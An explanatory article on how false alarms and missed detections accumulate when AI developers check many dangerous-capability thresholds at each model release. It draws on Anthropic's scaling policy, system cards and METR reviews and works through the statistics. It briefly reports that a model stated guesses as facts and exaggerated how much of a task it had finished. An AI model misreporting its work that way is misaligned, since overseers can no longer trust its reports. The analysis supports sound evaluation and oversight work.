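# Multiple comparisons when many capability thresholds are checked at every AI model release

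## What a capability threshold check decides and how it can be wrong

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new model for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as skill at designing biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. Several of these companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. A developer with several thresholds and several releases a year makes dozens of comparisons between a model and a threshold, and any of them can be wrong. The more tests a developer runs, the more likely it is that at least one gives a false result by chance, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, but this also makes real effects harder to detect, a serious drawback when the effect is a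 dangerous ability in an AI model.

Developers write their thresholds into documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have one, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a threshold as marking a capability that would bring intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Setting the level early means the company does not have to start arguing about what counts as dangerous when a finished product is waiting for release.

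Frameworks differ in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Some list the safeguards that the developer must then have, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to maintain protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, including access controls, security controls and classifier guards, which are programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. Crossing a threshold can also affect development. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model known as Astra after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

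### One threshold in detail

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, contains a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic regards it as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

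The second case requires Anthropic to observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

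Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to start ambitious security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers, to keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development activity, and to assess its models' behavior systematically. At least one outside expert would review its published findings. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk. Declaring the threshold met by mistake could therefore lead to a great deal of unnecessary work and perhaps a delay, while failing to declare it when it had been met would leave an unusually powerful research tool in use without the extra precautions.

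The events of autumn 2026 show how hard it can be to tell which mistake is being made. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, concludes that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic saw no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and the model was not close to substituting for its researchers.

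METR staff meanwhile spent eleven weeks at the company, and on November 5 they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main estimate was that Anthropic's capability scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, as the newsletter writer Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

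On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it again did not declare the threshold reached. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision, though he accepted the company's verdict on its higher biological threshold.

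METR's interval includes both a true rate of 1.5, which is well short of the bar, and one of 2.8, which is well above it. More data would narrow the interval but would not settle the dispute, because the parties must also agree on the baseline and on how much of the speedup came from AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledged in its July notes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

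### Why one check cannot settle the matter

The second case of the R&D threshold depends on the pace of a whole company, but most checks examine a single model. The developer gives the model a set of evaluations, which are structured tests of ability in one domain. It often compares each score with an evaluation cutoff, the score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. The easiest approach is to compare the new model with older ones that the developer has already judged safe enough. If that does not settle the question, the developer can test for particular skills that experts see as bottlenecks to an attack, or have people act out much of an attack with and without the model's help. These more realistic tests take more time and people.

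Many tests are small. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. Even when a test is hard enough, 38 tasks give an imprecise score. Suppose each task is pass or fail, and the model would pass half of all tasks of this kind. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on one such test and the model's long-run average, is then the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 38, or about 8 percentage points. A model with a true pass rate of 50% could easily score 42% or 58%.

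Human judges have the same problem. Anthropic reports that three chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave toward a weapon on a scale from 0 to 4. Two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which is a 3, and the third gave it a 0. If the third had agreed with the others, the average would have been 3 instead of 2. Small changes in how a developer runs a test also matter. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on an older version of a virology exam, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on an updated version. Anthropic did not regard the differences as meaningful, and it is probably right. But if the cutoff had been 0.57, only Opus 5 would have exceeded it on the older version and only Mythos 5 on the updated one.

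Scores can also mislead because the tests use stand-ins for real harm. Nobody can let a model help build a real weapon to see whether it works. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology exam, where human experts averaged 0.221, but a good exam result may not mean the model could help someone make a working pathogen. Anthropic intends to drop another test, in which the model designs DNA fragments that can get past the screening systems of gene synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. A version of the model without safeguards also scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test looked saturated and the model had been persuading simulated people.

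Stand-ins can also make a model look safer than it is. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse during the test, which lowers their scores but not their ability, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version with the safeguards removed. METR (2026) found that a staff survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Outside testers often depend on what the developer tells them. For its check of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a small number of its own tests during 10 business days of access.

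Adding tasks, runs and judges reduces errors that come from chance, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong skill. The statistical terms below describe only chance errors. They also assume a fixed rule for raising an alarm, because without one no one can calculate how often the check would fail. Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number on its biological tests would have triggered the threshold.

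### The two errors and how statisticians measure them

A check compares one model with one capability threshold. A false alarm is a verdict of "crossed" on a model that is below the threshold. Anthropic would have raised a false alarm if it had declared its R&D threshold reached in November when its true rate of progress was 1.5 times the old one. A missed crossing is a verdict of "not crossed" on a model that has reached the threshold. If the true rate was 2.8 times the old one and AI was the cause, Anthropic missed a crossing.

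A statistical test starts from an assumption and rejects it only if the data are surprising enough. A rule-in test assumes that the model is below the threshold until the data show otherwise. A developer could just as well start from the opposite assumption. If the threshold were a doubled rate, neither assumption would be rejected with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because the interval includes 2.

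The p-value is the chance of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if the starting assumption is true. A p-value of 0.03 means that a model just below the threshold would score this high or higher about 3 times in 100. People often misread this as a 3% chance that the model is below the threshold, but that chance also depends on how likely the model was to have crossed the threshold in the first place.

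The significance level, or alpha, is the highest chance a single test allows of wrongly rejecting its starting assumption. A developer who sets it at 5% raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, and so accepts up to about 5 false alarms in every 100 checks of models below their thresholds. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a stated size. A check with 80% power misses about 2 in 10 real crossings of that size.

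Two further measures apply to a family, which is the set of tests whose errors someone chooses to count together, such as all the checks at one release. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false rejection in the family. If a model is at the edge of two thresholds and each is checked independently at the 5% level, this rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no rejections. For example, if the share of a developer's alarms each year that concern a model really below the threshold averages one in ten over many years, the false discovery rate is 10%.

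### An example to carry the numbers

A hypothetical developer tests its models for danger in four domains, say biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and large-scale manipulation. Each domain has a lower and a higher threshold, which makes 8 thresholds (Anthropic's table has four thresholds). The developer releases 6 models a year and checks each one against every threshold, so it makes 8 × 6 = 48 checks a year. Each check is a one-sided rule-in test at a 5% significance level, so only a high score can raise an alarm. Each has 80% power to detect a crossing of the size that matters.

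Each score can be expressed as its distance, in standard errors, from the average score of a model exactly at the threshold. In this unit, such a model's scores follow a normal distribution around zero, and 5% of them exceed 1.645 by chance. That value is the evaluation cutoff, and a score above it raises an alarm. A score of 1.2 has a p-value of about 0.12 and raises no alarm, while a score of 2 has a p-value of about 0.02 and does.

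A model that has really crossed the threshold scores higher on average. For 80% of its scores to clear the cutoff of 1.645, its average must be 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its middle. The crossing that matters is therefore a shift of 1.645 + 0.84, or 2.49 standard errors. A shift half as large raises an alarm only about 34% of the time.

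On a test of 38 pass-or-fail tasks, 2.49 standard errors equal about 20 percentage points, the difference between a model that passes half of the tasks and one that passes 70%. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same power would take roughly 150 tasks.

Unless stated otherwise, the errors in this example are independent, meaning that a mistake in one check does not change the probability of a mistake in another. Errors in real checks at one release are rarely independent, because all the checks test the same model and a flaw in how the developer ran it can affect every score.

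Should a developer change how much evidence it requires to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold because it makes 48 such checks a year? If so, should it require more evidence, to reduce false alarms, or less, to miss fewer real crossings?

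## Listing every test made at a release

The hypothetical developer makes 48 checks a year because it checks 8 thresholds at each of 6 releases. Real counts are more complicated because developers usually run several evaluations for each threshold and run many of them more than once. A full list has four levels: the domains of risk, the thresholds in each domain, the evaluations for each threshold, and the looks at each evaluation. Each time the developer asks the same question again counts as a look, for example when it tests a new snapshot (a copy of the model saved during training) or uses a different prompting set-up.

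The developer should write this list before it sees any scores. People remember the tests with striking results and forget the rest, so a list written afterward tends to be too short. Writing the list in advance is currently hard for AI models. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct the list from what the company publishes. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report of more than 200 pages released with the model, is detailed enough for a rough count of the tests.

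### Thresholds and releases

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. The other two cover automated R&D and AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, published under a California law on frontier AI. Anthropic describes it as sorting capabilities into tiers. Some of these tiers correspond to CB-1 and CB-2, so adding the two documents' thresholds together would count those two twice. The framework also has two tiers for cyberattacks and two for manipulation, which the policy has no thresholds for.

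Counted once each, these make eight thresholds, as many as the hypothetical developer has. Only about four were still open questions for Mythos 5.1: CB-2, automated R&D, and Tier 2 for both cyberattacks and manipulation. The R&D threshold has two alternative conditions, so one could also count five. As for the other four, Anthropic already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 for cyberattacks, accepted that the sabotage threshold applied, and had moved on to Tier 2 in its manipulation tests. A false alarm does little harm at a threshold whose safeguards are already running.

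Other companies' totals differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares several frameworks as they stood in November 2025. OpenAI had two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three domains (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement), for a total of six. Google DeepMind had one threshold each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, and two for machine learning R&D, for a total of five in those domains. With six releases a year, that would mean 36 checks for OpenAI and 30 for Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests, so an outsider could count the thresholds but not the evaluations under them.

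Releases are easier to count. Anthropic made at least eight in the seven months from April to November 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair once because the two are the same model with different safeguards. It published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, then released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also came out before September. The latest release was Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Eight thresholds at eight releases would make 64 checks, although only about half would concern open questions if the other releases resembled Mythos 5.1.

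Some of these checks nearly repeat earlier ones. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5, three weeks after Mythos 5.1, it found only modest differences between the two models on chemical and biological risks and again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 or the R&D threshold. The second verdict was a separate decision, but if the first was wrong, the second was probably wrong for the same reason.

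Counting releases also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes two models that the company has no plans to release. For automated R&D and sabotage, the danger comes largely from use inside the company, so these models need checks too. The same report describes changes to two thresholds, automated R&D and CB-2, since the previous report. Checks made in spring and autumn may therefore have the same name but test slightly different things.

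### Evaluations and cutoffs

The table shows a count of the evaluations used to check the thresholds for Mythos 5.1, excluding exercises with human participants, outside testing and summary measures such as Anthropic's capability index.

| Threshold | Verdict on Mythos 5.1 | Automated tests | Numerical cutoffs given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known weapons | Treated as reached | 4 | 5 |
| CB-2, new weapons | Not crossed | 2 | 5 |
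| Sabotage | Applies, but risk low | 3 | None |
| Automated R&D | Not crossed | 1 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks, two tiers | Tier 1 | 4 | None |
| Manipulation, two tiers | Tier 2 inconclusive | 2 | A range, without figures |

The total is 16 automated tests and 12 numerical cutoffs. The nine tests for sabotage, cyberattacks and manipulation have no stated numerical cutoff, and some of the other seven have more than one. For example, one CB-2 test was an RNA design test that 57 people had also taken. Anthropic compared the model's average with the 75th percentile of those people and with the best of them, on each of two scores, which makes four cutoffs. The other CB-2 test, on predicting whether modified viral shells will assemble, has one.

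Mythos 5.1 exceeded six of the ten chemical and biological cutoffs, including three of the five for CB-2. It exceeded one of the six only narrowly, scoring 0.81 on a virology task with a cutoff of 0.80. If exceeding any cutoff automatically counted as crossing the threshold, the model would have crossed CB-2. Anthropic treats the cutoffs as marks of "notable capability" and the two CB-2 tests as early indicators, so a high score does not prove that a model has reached the threshold. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The ten comparisons therefore contributed to two verdicts, and counting them as ten checks would overstate how often Anthropic could have declared a threshold crossed.

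The four cybersecurity tests produced a great deal of data, but none has a cutoff score that would decide the model's tier by itself. One of them, ExploitBench, involved 410 runs against flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In another, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the model in Tier 1 because it had not yet seen the model develop new kinds of attack, but said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

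Outside testing adds to the list. METR used 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, three tasks of its own, and a source of information that it could not disclose. It formed one overall impression instead of comparing each benchmark with a cutoff, and it stated that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. The 212 scores would therefore count as separate tests only if someone searched them for any single score high enough to raise an alarm.

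### Snapshots, attempts and set-ups

Anthropic usually tests several snapshots during training and bases the final verdict on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. The card does not give the number of snapshots, and it is inconsistent about which one produced the results. The summary of the policy evaluations states that they all used the final snapshot, but a later passage attributes several biology scores to an earlier version without safeguards. A reader therefore cannot tell how many times Anthropic checked each threshold, or whether it would have acted on a high score from an early snapshot if the final one had scored lower.

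Repeated attempts at a test do not add comparisons if only their average is compared with the cutoffs. Anthropic used this method for the RNA design test, averaging eight attempts by each model, which also made the results more precise. Taking the best of the eight attempts would have given each model eight chances to pass each cutoff. Mythos 5.1 would have exceeded one more cutoff if any single success had counted, because one of its attempts beat the best human participant at prediction. Anthropic did not report that the model's average did so.

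A developer could defend using either the average of the eight attempts or the best one, provided that it chooses before testing. One reason to use the best is that an attacker with access to the model can also try eight times and keep the best answer, at least if the attacker can recognize it. But the best result is more likely than the average to reflect luck, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts even if the model hasn't improved.

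The list grows further when developers run a test in several set-ups. For the viral shell test, Anthropic ran eight attempts under each of five conditions, which gave the model different tools and data. Only one of the five has a cutoff. Anthropic ran the manipulation test eight times at each of three difficulty levels in two scenarios, and reported each scenario's median at the hardest level. The published figures therefore come from 16 of the 48 runs. On ExploitBench, the model captured an average of 11.80 flags (marks of progress toward a working attack, out of 16) when it worked without interruption, and 12.61 when testers prompted it to continue after it stopped early. With a cutoff of 12, the result would have depended on the set-up.

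Suppose the hypothetical developer ran three evaluations for each threshold, each with its own cutoff, on two snapshots of every model. Its 48 checks would then involve 288 comparisons (48 × 3 × 2). If any one comparison could raise an alarm, the developer would have 288 chances a year to raise a false alarm. With the same models and risks, it would have 48 if it combined the three scores into one and looked only at the final snapshot.

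### Which tests form a family

The size of a family of tests depends on what the person counting the errors wants to know. A practical way to choose is to group tests together if a false result in any one of them would lead to the same wrong decision.

When a threshold has several evaluations, the effect of adding another depends on how the developer combines them. If the developer declares a crossing whenever any one of three scores exceeds its cutoff, each extra evaluation is another opportunity for a false alarm, and all three belong in one family. If all three scores must exceed their cutoffs, an extra evaluation makes false alarms rarer and missed crossings more common. Anthropic's documents contain both kinds of rule. Either of two conditions is enough to meet the R&D threshold, whereas a DNA test in the CB-1 group raises even a low level of concern only if the model satisfies all 5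 grading criteria for all 10 target pathogens, a total of 50 requirements. Mythos 5.1 satisfied all five criteria for only one pathogen.

Different thresholds are harder to group. Alarms for CB-2 and automated R&D lead to different safeguards with different costs, and one alarm can be false while the other is true. This is a good argument for treating each threshold as its own family. It would be odd for a company to demand stronger evidence of biological risk because it had also started testing for manipulation.

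The argument weakens if the consequences overlap. If an alarm in any domain would postpone the whole release, all eight checks affect whether it launches on schedule, and a manager estimating how often false alarms will cause delays should count all eight checks together. An outside reviewer judging how far to trust the company's alarms over a year would have to look at all 48 checks.

Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, rightly or wrongly, can change less than the written policy suggests. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying threats, and advise policymakers on them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 but applied expanded biological safeguards anyway.

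For the hypothetical developer, the main choices look like this:

| Errors to count together | Tests in the family | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, one release | 1 | Which safeguards this model needs in this domain |
| One domain, one release | 2 | How one team should respond to alarms at both levels |
| All thresholds, one release | 8 | Whether to launch on schedule |
| One threshold, one year | 6 | Whether to introduce a lasting safeguard |
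| All thresholds, one year | 48 | How reliable the testing program is |

The developer should also decide in advance which checks belong to the family. A score of 2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.02, raises an alarm if the check stands alone. It might not if the check is one of a family of eight and the developer requires stronger evidence from each. A developer that defines the family after seeing the score can in effect choose the verdict, even if every calculation is correct.

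### Verdicts without an error rate

A reader can count all eight of Anthropic's thresholds but can't calculate an error rate for all of them. Anthropic says its most important reason for concluding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the R&D threshold was its own staff's experience. Employees had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Among other faults, it stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how much of a task it had finished. Anthropic did not run the automated R&D tasks it had used for earlier models, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

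Some of the evidence is still numerical. Anthropic has an internal test called CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of problems that the company's engineers once solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower, but the 85% figure is itself a judgement. Staff impressions also affected how Anthropic interpreted the results. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on CoBench than Claude Opus 5, but employees felt that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work, and the company suggested that the lower score might be a quirk of the test. That may well be correct, but no significance level describes how such a conclusion is reached.

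Anthropic had relied on its staff's judgment before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February risk report, notes that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company's finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Because a survey has sampling error, even if all 16 people in a random sample answered that a model could not do their colleagues' work, up to 17% of all staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. That figure does not measure how often employees are wrong about the model.

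The biological verdict also depends on people's assessments of the model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, attributes most of the verdict to exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and found its judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Anthropic had sensible reasons to call the model's high manipulation score inconclusive. However, a developer that can set aside a high score after seeing it will raise fewer false alarms than its cutoff implies and miss more real threshold crossings. Estimating how many more it will miss requires knowing when it would set a score aside.

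Mowshowitz calls such marginal decisions "a function of vibes", in that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model feels like a step too far. He adds that the decisions are good most of the time. Judgement also has advantages over a fixed test, since months of daily use expose a model to more kinds of work than any benchmark, and employees can notice a weakness that no one thought to test. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR reported in its study of R&D at Anthropic that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it.

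This limits what a formal correction can do, because the usual corrections lower the significance level of each test in a family, and a verdict reached by judgement has no significance level. Anthropic's 12 numerical cutoffs don't have significance levels either. To calculate one, a developer could work out how much a score would vary if it repeated the test, but it would also need to know how a model just below a threshold such as CB-2 tends to score, and there is no agreed example of such a model. The developer could still apply a correction to the cutoffs, but the corrected error rate would describe the indicators, and the verdict could contradict them.

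The hypothetical developer knows the error rate of every check, which is unrealistic. If it judged two of its eight thresholds by staff impressions, 12 of its 48 checks would have no known error rate. A calculation based on the other 36 would give only a minimum for the chance of at least one false alarm in the year.

A company could estimate part of the missing error rate by testing its judges. It could give staff several unnamed models, including some that everyone agrees are well below the threshold, and record how often staff declare that those models have crossed it. That would give a rough false alarm rate. The company could not measure missed crossings in the same way for thresholds that are still open, because it has no model that it knows has crossed them.

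## How errors add up over thresholds and releases

In the running example, a check on a model just below a threshold has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so it has a 95% chance of raising none. If the developer checks eight thresholds and the errors are independent, the chance that no check raises a false alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times, which is 66%. The chance of at least one false alarm is the remaining 34%. For m checks at significance level alpha, the general formula is

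1 − (1 − alpha)^m

Over a year of 48 independent checks at alpha = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 91%. The average number of false alarms is the number of checks times alpha, which is 0.4 per release and 2.4 a year.

*Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (Bishop, Lakens and Sainani, 2023) applies the same arithmetic to a medical trial that measures six independent outcomes of an ineffective treatment. The chance that at least one outcome looks like an improvement is 26.5%, the same as the chance that the hypothetical developer raises at least one false alarm about a single threshold over six releases.

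Particle physicists call the problem the look-elsewhere effect. In 1968 Rosenfeld estimated that researchers were producing at least 100,000 graphs a year in which a chance bump could pass for a new particle. A bump four standard errors high appears by chance about once in 32,000 graphs, so the field could expect about three such bumps a year. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) calculate in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that at five standard errors it could expect one every 35 years. AI developers run far fewer tests than that, but the evaluation cutoff in the running example is only 1.645 standard errors.

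The 34% and 91% are worst cases, because they assume every model is just below every threshold. If a model's true ability is one standard error below a threshold, the chance of a false alarm on that threshold drops from 5% to 0.4%. If all eight abilities are that far below their thresholds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3% per release and 18% per year. On a test of 38 tasks, one standard error is only about 8 percentage points, so false alarms are most likely in the last few releases before a real crossing.

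The number m should also exclude thresholds the model has actually reached, since an alarm there is correct. If Anthropic's checks had worked like the hypothetical ones, and Claude Mythos 5.1 had been just below the four thresholds still open for it, the chance of a false alarm at that release would have been 19%.

### When the checks share their errors

The errors of the eight checks at a release tend to occur together. For example, a model with strong general reasoning may do well on stand-in tests in all four domains without having the dangerous skill in any of them, which would cause several false alarms at once.

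Statisticians describe this with a correlation, a number that is 0 when two scores vary independently and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. If the correlation between any two of the eight scores is 0.5, half the variance in each score's random error is common to all eight tests and half is specific to that test. For normally distributed scores, the chance of at least one false alarm per release then falls from 34% for independent scores to about 22%. With a correlation of 1 it falls to 5%, because the eight checks always agree. Over six releases whose errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77% with a correlation of 0.5 and 26% with a correlation of 1.

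The average number of false alarms is 0.4 per release whatever the correlation, so when errors are more correlated, fewer releases have false alarms, but those that do have more of them. A release with any false alarms has 1.2 on average if the errors are independent, 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5, and 8 if it is 1. Grouped alarms are better for a manager who worries about delayed launches, because one delay covers them all, but they don't reduce the average workload of teams that must build safeguards in each domain.

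The size of the correlation between real checks is uncertain, but scores on ordinary AI benchmarks tend to rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports average correlations between benchmarks of 0.56 and 0.73 in two earlier studies. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single underlying factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 79.4% for a set of recent frontier models. Particular pairs of tests can still be almost unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

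Most of the correlation in these studies does not come from shared error. If models that are good at biology are also good at hacking, they will tend to cross thresholds in both domains together, and those alarms will be correct. Some of the correlation also comes from comparing small models with large ones, whereas a developer's successive flagship models differ much less. The 0.5 in the example is therefore an illustration. If the developer knows only that the errors are positively correlated, it can treat 34% as an upper limit on the chance of at least one false alarm. However the errors are related, that chance cannot exceed 40%, the sum of the eight separate risks.

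A developer that has an estimate of the correlation between checks can use a formula described by Bishop and colleagues to convert it into an effective number of independent tests. For six outcomes, the formula gives 6 effective tests when the correlation is 0, 5.2 when it is 0.4, 2.8 when it is 0.8, and 1 when it is 1. For eight checks with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 6.25, which implies a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. The full calculation gives 22%, so the formula slightly overstates the risk here.

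### Missed crossings and late detection

Missed crossings add up in the same way, with the miss rate in place of alpha. If a model has really crossed three thresholds and each check has 80% power, the chance of detecting all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the chance of missing at least one is 49%. For all eight verdicts to be right, the developer must also avoid false alarms at the other five thresholds. If the model is just below all five, the chance that all eight verdicts are right is 0.51 × 0.95^5, or about 40%.

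Correlation has a less welcome effect on misses, as the table shows.

| Event at one release | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm, eight thresholds not reached | 34% | 22% | 5% |
| At least one miss, three thresholds reached | 49% | 39% | 20% |
| All three missed, three thresholds reached | 0.8% | 5% | 20% |

When errors are independent, a model that crosses three thresholds will almost certainly set off at least one alarm, which may prompt the developer to look harder at the other two. Correlated errors make it much more likely that all three crossings are missed. For example, a model that refuses many test questions in every domain could appear safe in all of them.

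A missed crossing may come to light at a later release, so it also matters how long detection takes. Suppose that the developer checks the threshold at every release, that each check has the same power, and that the errors are independent. Let D be the average delay, counted in releases after the one in which the model first crosses. If the check detects the crossing immediately, the delay is zero. Otherwise one release goes by and the developer is back where it started, so the total expected delay is 1 + D. This gives D = (1 − power) × (1 + D), and therefore

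D = (1 − power) / power

With 80% power, the average delay is 0.25 releases, or about two weeks for a developer that releases a model every two months. If the model is only half as far above the threshold, power falls to about 34% and the average delay grows to 1.9 releases, or almost four months. Raising the cutoff to prevent false alarms lowers power and so lengthens delays.

Real models are more likely to cross a threshold gradually. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold at one release, and each later model is about 1.25 standard errors further above it. The chances of detection at successive releases are 5%, 34%, 80% and 98%, and the average delay is about 1.7 releases. Most of this delay comes from the first two releases, when the model has barely crossed and is perhaps not much more dangerous than a model just below the threshold. But if crossing the threshold requires stronger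 safeguards, the developer has operated without them for more than three months on average.

### Repeated looks at the same threshold

When a developer tests the same threshold several times within one release, the effect on the errors depends on how it combines the results.

One rule is to raise an alarm if the result of any look exceeds the cutoff. With three independent looks, the chance of a false alarm at one threshold rises from 5% to 14%, and the hypothetical developer would average 6.8 false alarms a year instead of 2.4. But the chance of missing a real crossing falls from 20% to 0.8%.

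False alarms increase more slowly when each look adds new data to the old, as when a developer adds tasks to a test and recalculates the score. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments at the 5% level. The chance of declaring a difference at some point is 14% with five looks at the growing data, 19% with ten and 53% with 1,000. Five tests on separate data would give 23%. The chance is lower for growing data because each look reuses earlier data, but with unlimited looks a false result is certain.

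Physicists also face this problem as their data accumulate. Grosso and colleagues consider it minor in their field, because physicists require an effect of five standard errors and usually analyze a few large batches of data. A developer testing at the 5% level does not have that margin.

The opposite rule is to rerun a test after a high score and accept the first run that falls below the cutoff. A developer may do this in good faith, since software faults sometimes do cause surprising scores. But if the developer allows up to three runs, a real crossing leads to an alarm only when all three exceed the cutoff. At 80% power, the chance of that is 51%, so the developer misses 49% of real crossings instead of 20%. The chance of a false alarm falls to about 1 in 8,000 per check, which may make the testing program seem very reliable.

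A release deadline makes this kind of rerun more tempting. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) list motivated reasoning as a barrier to good testing, because people dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. A developer could have both problems at once if it treats any high score as an alarm in a domain where it expects danger and reruns high scores in a domain where it doesn't.

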